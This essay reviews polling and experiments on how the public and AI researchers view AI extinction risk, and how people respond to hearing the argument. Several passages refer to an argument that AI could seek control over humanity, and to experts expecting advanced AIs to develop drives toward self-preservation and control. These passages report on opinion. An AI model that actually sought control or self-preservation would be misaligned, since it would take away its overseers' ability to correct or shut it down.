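*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked students about extinction. The researchers invited every Harvard undergraduate to take part in April 2024, and 326 did. An attention check read "While using generative AI, I have been abducted by an alien" and told students which answer to choose. The researchers excluded the 53 who chose a different answer, which left 273.

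Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the students' 40% with the voters' 70% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their report on a book event at Harvard. YouGov polled the voters, 1,001 Americans, in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Kestin and Soares warn that the surveys differed in population, timing and context.

The students and voters differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the effect of education. The students were nearly all in their late teens or early twenties, while the voters were adults of every age. The students also attended one very selective university and chose to answer a survey about AI. They answered nine months after the voters did, and young people's views of AI can change quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024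 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise from 58% to 63% among people over 65.

The students could also choose "neutral", so not all of the 60% who didn't agree with the statement disagreed with it. Because undergraduates don't have degrees yet, Quinnipiac would have counted nearly all of the students among the less educated.

To test fairly whether education makes people more dismissive, researchers would need to ask Harvard students and people their age who never went to university the same question in the same month. Among the students in the Harvard survey, the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement than the 175 who had not, which is some evidence against that idea. If the class made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about once in 200 surveys.

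However, students chose to take the class, so it may have attracted people who already thought AI would be powerful. Two of the four researchers belonged to a student AI safety group that helped run the survey, and the group's members may have been more eager than most to respond.

The students also resembled the wider public in agreeing without treating the issue as a priority. When the researchers asked them to describe in their own words their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 wrote about lost jobs and nine about extinction.

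### What AI experts know

Few AI researchers rule out a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 16.2%.

Working in technology more broadly seems to make little difference. In March 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 51% were not. Leaving out the workers with no opinion, 54% were dismissive, close to the 52% for the country as a whole. (Someone who once sold phones may have counted as a technology worker.)

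Technical knowledge of AI is also different from knowledge of the control argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured both in a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four ordinary machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. One of the safety concepts was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind step 3 of the control argument.

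Most of these experts barely knew the term. 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.)

The experts who were least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. However, the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A study of whether expertise makes people worry about AI could therefore find opposite results depending on which kind of expertise it measured.

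Field suggests that experts may be doubtful more because they haven't read the safety literature than because they disagree with it. But concern may also lead people to read it, since a researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone has more reason to find out what instrumental convergence means than one who thinks the fear is silly.

Safety researchers further complicate the findings, because they choose the job out of concern and then learn the vocabulary through it. They made up about a tenth of Field's respondents, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported his study. They could have affected the results considerably. Of those who knew the concept of "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. About 25 people knew the concept, so about four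 of them agreed. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%, and the gap shrinks by nearly half. With only 15 people left, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

Field also tested whether reading would change the experts' minds. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts' views hardly changed, whichever passage they read. This is weak evidence against the idea that doubters simply haven't heard the case. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

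Many of the experts shared the public's objections. 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best scientists is too far away to worry about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that we can always turn them off. But 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Since 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", some experts must have expected these drives without being familiar with the term for them.

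Of the experts surveyed, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth apparently held both views. The experts were also less divided than they first appear, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But with a response rate of about 10%, the percentages are better evidence of how these opinions relate than of how common they are among AI researchers.

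Quinnipiac measured only how much members of the public think they know about AI. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. These self-ratings may reflect confidence as much as knowledge, since 22% of the youngest generation said they knew a great deal, compared with only 3% of people born before 1946.

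### Everyday use

Frequent users of AI tend to fear it less. In April 2026, NORC surveyed 1,221 adults online for Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. According to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, from Greece's Gazzetta, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

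The true gap may be smaller than the survey found. If each group had about 450 people and the weighting was what Chapman's overall margin implies, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly nine points. The question also covered only politics.

That fear ranked third in Chapman's survey, shared by 51.9% of all respondents, although Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes that the order of third to tenth place is uncertain. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) includes the fear of AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2% shared, contrary to the magazine's report that Chapman had never asked about AI before.

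In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio said he couldn't tell from Chapman's data whether familiarity leads to trust or technology enthusiasts are already optimists. Fear may also keep people from using AI. When Verasight asked 498 people who weren't using it for their main reasons, 47% said they didn't need it, but 44% said they didn't trust it and 28% were concerned about its effects on society.

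The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July, found larger differences by AI use. In the table, non-users had not used AI in the past month, heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users fell in between.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
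| Its effect on education and skills will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its effect on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about AI's overall effect, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Nearly two thirds of heavy users wanted more regulation. They seem to have come to see benefits in AI while still seeing its dangers.

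Annenberg had interviewed mostly the same people in February and March. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%, although pessimism did not rise in the population as a whole. Some worried users giving up AI could explain this. But each survey included only about 200 to 250 non-users, so the rise in their pessimism could also be due to chance.

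Willingness to use AI is a poor measure of how people would respond to the control argument. Jacob Coxon helped to build AI systems and still warned against them, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna mock both AI products and talk of doom. Using a chatbot teaches people what AI can do today, but they may conclude from this that the danger is either near or far off. Siri's mistakes convinced one person in the Rethink Priorities survey that it was far off, but someone whose chatbot writes working software in a minute might decide the opposite.

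### Income, gender and age

People with more schooling also tend to have higher incomes and use AI more, so it is hard to tell which of these explains a difference in opinion. Verasight found that 74% of graduates had used AI in the past month, compared with 53% of people with a high school education or less. Use also rose with household income, from 48% among people with less than $50,000 to 71% among those with more than $150,000.

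A difference in AI use can look like a direct effect of education. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of non-users and about 35% of users expected AI to be bad for the country. If use were the only thing that affected this opinion, and people used AI at the rates Verasight found, then by a rough calculation about 40% of graduates and 44% of the least educated would be pessimistic. A pollster might attribute this gap to education itself, though education had only made graduates likelier to use AI. To avoid this mistake, the pollster would need to compare graduates and non-graduates who used AI equally often.

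Richer people are more enthusiastic about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of people in households earning more than $200,000 were excited about it, compared with 29% of those in households earning less than $50,000. Fox News found in April 2026 that 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 viewed it favourably. Trippenbach and colleagues found in their five-country survey that optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. They suggest that people see AI as part of a system, and that those who do well out of the system trust it more. But 55% of people with incomes above $150,000 also felt anxious about the rise of AI in Verasight's survey, compared with 45% of those with incomes below $50,000, who were more often neutral.

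In Quinnipiac's results, 25% of men were unconcerned about AI, compared with 12% of women, a gap about twice as wide as the one between graduates and non-graduates. In the Harvard survey, by contrast, male students were more likely than female students to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Age can hide a difference in opinion between people who use AI and people who don't, as well as create one. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Yet only 15% of the younger group had gone a month without using AI, compared with 34% of the older group. Frequent users tend to be more optimistic about AI, but many of them are young, and young people are more pessimistic for other reasons. The gap in optimism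 between users and non-users of the same age is therefore probably wider than the gap between all users and all non-users.

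## Online exposure and political identity

Young people do much of their reading and talking online, where they may see jokes about AI doom long before anyone explains why people are worried. Some campaigners think that hearing the jokes first makes people resist the argument that AI could seek control. They expect someone who has already heard that the warnings are hype to assume the argument is hype too.

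The people supposedly most affected are on the left. Kross (2024), in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, asked whether campaigners could honestly persuade a mass audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across the board, might kill everyone. In an earlier comment, which a reader quotes below the post, Kross wrote that the "educated savvy left-leaning online person" believes that AI art is bad, that capitalism is the real danger, and that the talk of extinction is fake, a bid by technology companies for rules that suit them. He added "as far as I can gather" and gave no data, so his description is a hypothesis rather than evidence.

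The reader, Rana Dexsin, had noticed something similar among less technical friends. Anyone who implied that AI was more than mass theft from artists, or that it might ever exceed human intelligence, lost the argument at once. But Dexsin also knew working-class people who used AI pictures without strong feelings, and called the account partly speculation.

### How a dismissal might spread

Kross expects the first thing people hear about AI to shape every later conversation, and suspects that many people copy their opinions from the first stylish video they watched. Older research on persuasion gives this some support. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read weak arguments against everyday beliefs, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, along with rebuttals, were less swayed by stronger arguments later. A post that mocks a weak version of the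 control argument could similarly make its readers more resistant to a better version.

Anyone told that warnings about AI are hype also learns that the warnings exist. Most people had already encountered the idea of an AI takeover in films or the news. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo which found that news outlets often present AI as something to fear, an opaque machine beyond human control. If first impressions determined people's views on the subject, most people would have started out alarmed.

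Sharing a group's opinion can also become a sign of belonging to it. One person's view of AI has almost no effect on what AI does, but it may greatly affect what their friends think of them, so it can be sensible to go along with the group. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans from early 2026, gives examples. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he was limiting his posts on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there was "really fraught". A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him off the earth too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for the big technology companies.

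Social pressure affects what people post more directly than what they believe. Someone who keeps quiet on Bluesky can still tell a pollster that AI frightens them, so a group's posts may make it look more dismissive than it is.

The third proposed mechanism is that a slogan spreads more easily than an argument. Suppose a listener accepts each of the argument's four steps independently with probability 0.8. The chance of accepting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The slogan "It's hype" makes only one claim, so at the same rate a listener accepts it 80% of the time. Retelling widens the difference. If each person who accepts a message tells one other person, the third listener accepts the slogan about 51% of the time and the argument about 7% of the time.

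These numbers assume that people judge each step independently, but those who accept step 2 are probably more likely to accept step 3. The share who accept the whole argument could range from 20%, if each step lost a different fifth of the audience, to 80%, if the same people accepted every step. Doubters may also find some steps much less likely than others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four probabilities of its own and includes a scenario, which it links with Yann LeCun, where one of the four is 50% and the other three are 1% each. A shorter argument would do little to persuade someone with those views.

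A long argument also deserves less confidence because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Four uncertain steps are less likely to all be true than the weakest is on its own, so a listener who remains unconvinced may have reasoned well. But anyone who thought each step was 80% likely and independent of the others would have to give the conclusion a probability of at least about 41%, which would be terrifying.

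Slogans also depend on steps, but these go unstated. To get from "it's hype" to "there is no danger", a listener has to believe that companies profit from the warnings and would issue them even if they were false, and that warnings from people with nothing to sell are also worthless. People who warn about AI have slogans too, such as Andrew Critch's line about smarter things outsmarting us and the four-word "AI could kill everyone". Brevity therefore helps explain why slogans beat arguments, but not why dismissive slogans would beat frightening ones.

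### Anti-memes

Some campaigners think people lose track of the argument more than they reject it. Connor Leahy calls such an idea an anti-meme, meaning one that is by its nature hard to take in. People seem to agree with it, then talk and act as though they had never heard it, or respond to a different claim. For example, campaigners complain that they explain why a dangerous machine needn't be conscious, and a minute later they are discussing whether AI is conscious.

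There are more ordinary explanations for this. People may disagree but be too polite to say so, find the argument difficult, or have more urgent things to think about. The word "anti-meme" adds something only if people fail to retain the idea more often than these explanations would predict. Otherwise, a campaigner can use the word to excuse any outcome, counting both rejection and forgetting as signs that the idea is unusually hard to retain.

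An experiment could test whether the argument that AI could seek control is an anti-meme. In a method that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett made famous in 1932, one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on down a chain, while the researcher records what drops out. A researcher could do this with the control argument and with an argument of similar length, difficulty and plausibility, such as how overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. If the control argument lost content faster, even in chains of people who said they understood and agreed with it, that would be evidence that it is an anti-meme. If both arguments lost content at the same rate, that would suggest the control argument is hard to pass on merely because it is long.

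Most Americans now tell pollsters they have some fear of the argument's conclusion, so the conclusion, at least, is not an anti-meme. If any part of the argument is hard to retain, it is probably steps 2 and 3, which Critch's line leaves out.

### What people see online

The best-documented counter-narrative in left-wing writing is that AI is only autocomplete. Kagan-Kans quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all describing language models as machines that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. He also cites a social media post with more than 70,000 likes that said ChatGPT doesn't know things and just completes sentences. He traces the idea to a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots".

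Kagan-Kans compares this to pointing out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is true but doesn't show that the gas has little effect. Similarly, a machine that chooses one word at a time may still write a working plan. Bender's own claim is the philosophical one that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning, and the control argument doesn't include the claim that it can.

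His examples show that the idea circulates, but he picked them to make a point. The likes don't show how many readers disagreed with the post or how many frightening posts the same people had seen that week.

Systematic studies are scarce, and none measures which side of the debates about AI an ordinary user meets first. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and others in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from training, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. They also note that there is still little research on AI discourse at this scale.

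*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) examined 300 tweets containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", collected over three weeks in 2019. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence; some of the others were about the basketball player Allen Iverson. Eight tweets concerned existential risk, seven oppression and discrimination, and six economic inequality. Existential risk was therefore a rare subject, but no rarer than either of the present harms it supposedly crowds out. The study recorded only the subject of each tweet, so some of the eight may have been making fun of the idea.

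*Why They Disagree* (2025) recorded attitudes by using a language model to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks from 364 speaker appearances on recorded episodes and sort them by topic. Some conclusions fell under more than one topic, which gave 3,215 pairings of a conclusion with a topic. Of these, 43% were pessimistic, 37% optimistic and 20% neutral. One speaker, who thought that today's dangers came more from misuse and unreliable systems than from systems being too capable, counted as an optimist about existential risk and a pessimist about reliability. The totals cover every kind of AI risk, but they suggest that the audience heard pessimism as well as reassurance.

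*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how news, research coverage, Reddit and TikTok discussed language models in health care. It found that the platforms differed in how often they mentioned risks, so what people hear about AI depends on where they hear it. Testing the hypothesis requires a similar comparison for talk of an AI takeover, but nobody appears to have made one, on those platforms or on YouTube. Search trends are no substitute because they record what people look for rather than what appears in their feeds.

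Campaigners disagree about whether the internet helps or hurts them. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post, argues that they should look past a "small demographic of terminally online people" to the general public, who readily believe that greedy companies might get everyone killed. One commenter replied that some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's tweets and some long interviews about the danger have millions of views. Neither the post nor the comment offers evidence of how seeing this material affected people's opinions.

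### Who is more worried

Polls mostly find more worry among the people who have had most contact with talk about AI, which suggests that time online doesn't make people dismissive. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users were then early adopters, and many had presumably read a lot about AI online. In late 2024, MarketingProfs reports, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that adults under 30 had become more worried about AI in daily life and less excited about it.

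*Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites a study that comes closer to measuring exposure. In that study, people who paid more attention to content about AI also saw greater economic risks from it, such as job losses. But worried people may seek out such content, and the finding concerns economic risks rather than the risk of AI seeking control.

All of these results are correlations, and none of the surveys asked how long people spent online or what they read there. The 2026 polls in which heavy users were more hopeful than non-users suggest the opposite, but they asked about AI's effect on the country, not extinction.

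An experiment could separate cause from effect. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid some Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, those people knew less about the news and were less politically polarised than similar people who had stayed on. Adding a few questions about AI to a study like that would cost very little and provide better evidence than more anecdotes about Bluesky.

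### The liberal trend

YouGov's polling on whether AI will cause the end of humanity is the hardest test of the hypothesis that left-wing politics and the internet combined to make people dismissive. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, liberal concern had risen 19 points to 61%, while conservative concern had barely changed, at 44%. If the hypothesis were correct, liberal concern should have fallen, or at least lagged behind conservative concern.

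This rules out the idea that dismissal is the normal view on the American left, but dismissal could still be common among the savvy online people Kross describes. They could write most of the magazine articles on the subject and still make up only 5% of liberals. Even if all of them dismissed the danger, they would lower the liberal figure by at most five points, too little to show up in a national poll.

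That may be what Kagan-Kans noticed, since his evidence comes largely from writers and academics. He says that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than the intellectuals do. One of them, the New York state assemblyman Alex Bores, told him that constituents who approached him were worried about AI's abilities, not dismissive of them. People on the left disagreed about his essay. Bracy mostly sided with it in *The Critics are Right*, though she called a rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant persuasive. A furious reply on the games site Aftermath objected that attitudes to technology don't follow political lines, and that every leftist its author knew loved high-speed rail.

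Kross could also have been right in January 2024 and wrong by 2026, because people who take their opinions from their friends can change their minds quickly once a few of those friends do.

Other polls also show the left more worried, by margins that depend on the question.

| Poll | Opinion | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
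| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About 72% of Harris voters | About 60% of Trump voters | About 12 |
| Public First, September 2026 | Development should pause | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
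| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% of Democrats | About 50% of Republicans | About 25 |

In Public First's poll, 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters called the risk of AI destroying humanity significant. If each group had about 700 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five points. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* found little difference between the parties in the poll, and The Blaze remarked on how closely they agreed. They did agree at the extreme, where 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

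There was less sign of a political divide a year earlier. In data from October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern across 16 worries about AI. The full statistical model, which included politics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. The overall score combined extinction with worries such as inequality, so it could have missed a divide over extinction.

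### Why liberals moved

One explanation is that most people don't have time to study AI, so they take their position from politicians they trust. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. Liberals therefore had a cue to worry, while conservatives had a cue to relax. The conservative cue could also explain the flat line for conservatives, if the events of 2026 would otherwise have frightened them as much as everyone else.

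The timing only partly fits an explanation based on party cues. Democrats were already nine points more concerned than Republicans in March, six months before Trump wrote of a "hoax". Cues on the right also conflict. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a Washington forum that called for a much tougher response to AI. In the AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, although Trump opposed slowing it down.

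Another possibility is that people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of it. Joe Biden was president in 2023, when conservatives were slightly more concerned, and Trump was president in 2026. In Pew's polls on AI in daily life, the more concerned party also changed. If this is the main reason, the gap should shrink or reverse after a Democrat next wins the presidency, regardless of how AI develops.

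Liberals may also have come to dislike AI in general, and people who dislike something tend to answer every question about it more negatively. About two thirds of Democrats told the AP they were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. In March, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). However, general dislike can't be the full explanation. Talking Points Memo argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are separate, and about 60% of voters support limits on new data centres, regardless of party.

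Distrust of technology companies is the most interesting explanation, because it was also supposed to explain why the online left dismissed the danger. Whether distrust leads people to dismiss the danger or to fear it may depend on whether they think the technology works. Someone who dismissed a company's warnings because they thought its product was only autocomplete has a reason to fear the company once the product writes working software or breaks into other people's systems. This explanation requires only that liberals took the technology more seriously in 2026 than in 2023, not that they trusted the companies more.

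Pollsters could test this explanation by asking the same people whether they trust AI companies, whether they think AI can do what the companies claim, and whether they fear for human survival. If the explanation is right, distrust of the companies should correlate with dismissing the risk among people who think AI is a fraud, and with fearing it among people who think AI works.

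## What happens when people hear the argument

Most people get their ideas about an AI takeover from films, headlines and their friends' posts. A poll can't show what they would think after someone explained the argument to them, so several researchers have tried to find out. They typically ask people how likely a catastrophe is, give them an article, a video or a talk, and ask again. The second answer should be about as low as the first if people strongly resist the argument, but it should move easily, perhaps in either direction, if they have never given it much thought.

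Few of these studies presented all four steps of the control argument. Most used broad warnings about AI, so they measure how people respond to the general case for worrying about AI rather than to any one step.

### Short arguments with and without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

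In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed the drop to a list of counterarguments printed under each argument. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the number of people raising and lowering their estimates about once in 17 polls, so even this small rise is uncertain.

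AI Impacts did not assign people at random to see the counterarguments, and the first poll was tiny, so other differences between the rounds may explain the reversal. Still, the reversal matters because people outside a survey usually hear both sides. One reader of the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument. Those replies might reverse the result again, which would make it hard to tell whether people were weighing the reasons or agreeing with whichever side they read last.

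People can sensibly lower their estimate after reading a fairly good argument. Someone who says 30% because famous scientists are frightened may expect the scientists' case to be overwhelming, so finding it only fairly good is a reason to lower that number. Other answers are harder to defend, such as that of one participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

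AI Impacts also included an argument unrelated to danger, that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It introduced this argument, like the others, as one that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, which AI Impacts took as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. On LessWrong, where *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also appeared, a reader said the music argument deserved a high rating as an argument that AI will contribute to music, though it was not a compelling argument for existential risk. Participants' risk estimates partly support the reader, since the music argument was the third worst at raising them.

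The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, which is surprising because campaigners use it constantly. One commenter pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Before reading anything, the median participant had said 11% and the average was 24%, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through very destructive tools. Arguments about machines as a new kind of agent were less effective. But only about 45 people read each argument, and perhaps nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few people could have changed the whole ranking.

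The way people entered their answers also made a big difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some of what looks like persuasion in this poll is therefore imprecise use of the slider. People with buttons gave much lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

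### Articles and videos

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes an earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. She surveyed 500 Dutch and American adults, 50 for each of ten published articles and videos, which ranged from newspaper opinion pieces to a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

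The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list of threats or moved it higher, and the figure for individual items ranged from 26% to 64%. These effects are much larger than those AI Impacts found, but the study had no control group, so high numbers are to be expected. People who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity will probably mention AI when asked for three threats, just as they would mention asteroids after a video about asteroids. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to see.

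The Observatory's scoring made this worse because it counted any rise in a participant's estimate as increased awareness and any fall as no effect. Under that rule, AI Impacts' main poll would have counted as raising awareness in 20% of its participants, although nearly as many lowered their estimates. The rise in the average estimate doesn't depend on the rule, so it is the better figure. Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that the participants came from Prolific, whose users are unusually liberal and educated.

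A second study, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Average estimates rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more, because items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* changed more people's lists of threats than items from Fox News did. Yet *Time* published both the article that raised estimates most, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one of the two that raised them least, so trust in the outlet can't explain everything. (Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, co-wrote the weak one, so nobody can accuse it of fixing the results.)

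The Existential Risk Observatory's question about causes of extinction is more useful when people answer it before reading anything. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who named AI, robots or computers among their three most likely causes. That share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With about 300 people in each survey, the latest rise is unlikely to be chance, though the Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 34% figure.

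These figures also suggest that the immediate effects fade. The warnings of spring 2023 were front-page news, so many Americans must have read or watched something like the items in the studies. If each item had permanently put AI on the lists of even a quarter of the people who saw it, the share naming AI a year later should have been well above 15%. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but the Observatory did not follow up with its own participants.

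### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour hearing the argument in person. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. Kestin had collected objections beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing.

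About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed a survey both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

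People who were newer to the argument moved most. Among the 15 who said they had heard "a little" about it before, nine went up and none went down, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. This is what one would expect if people respond to reasons they haven't heard before. However, the survey asked about previous knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they had known very little.

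The audience was also receptive from the start. They had chosen to attend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. We therefore can't infer from this event how people who dismiss the danger would react. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If the 91 attendees outside the matched group didn't change their minds at all, the average rise for the whole room was about 3 points.

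Social pressure could account for some of that rise. Answers were anonymous, but people who have just listened to a likeable speaker for an hour know what he would like them to say. Soares was also a co-author of the paper, so he had an interest in finding that his talk worked. The paper lists most of these weaknesses and reports the experts' move in the other direction, so it doesn't read as promotional. Still, somebody else should repeat the study with a second group that hears a talk on another subject.

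The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence also tended to rise most among people whose estimates rose most, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker could equally have produced both results, since one might expect an hour on a question that divides experts to leave people less sure.

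### A formal debate

In June 2023, the Canadian organisation Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. All four are well-known researchers. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed.

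Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. The totals would look the same if 20% of the audience had switched to "no" and 17% to "yes". The voting system had also broken down, so people voted later by email, and nobody has said how many did. A three-point difference could easily come from which people replied.

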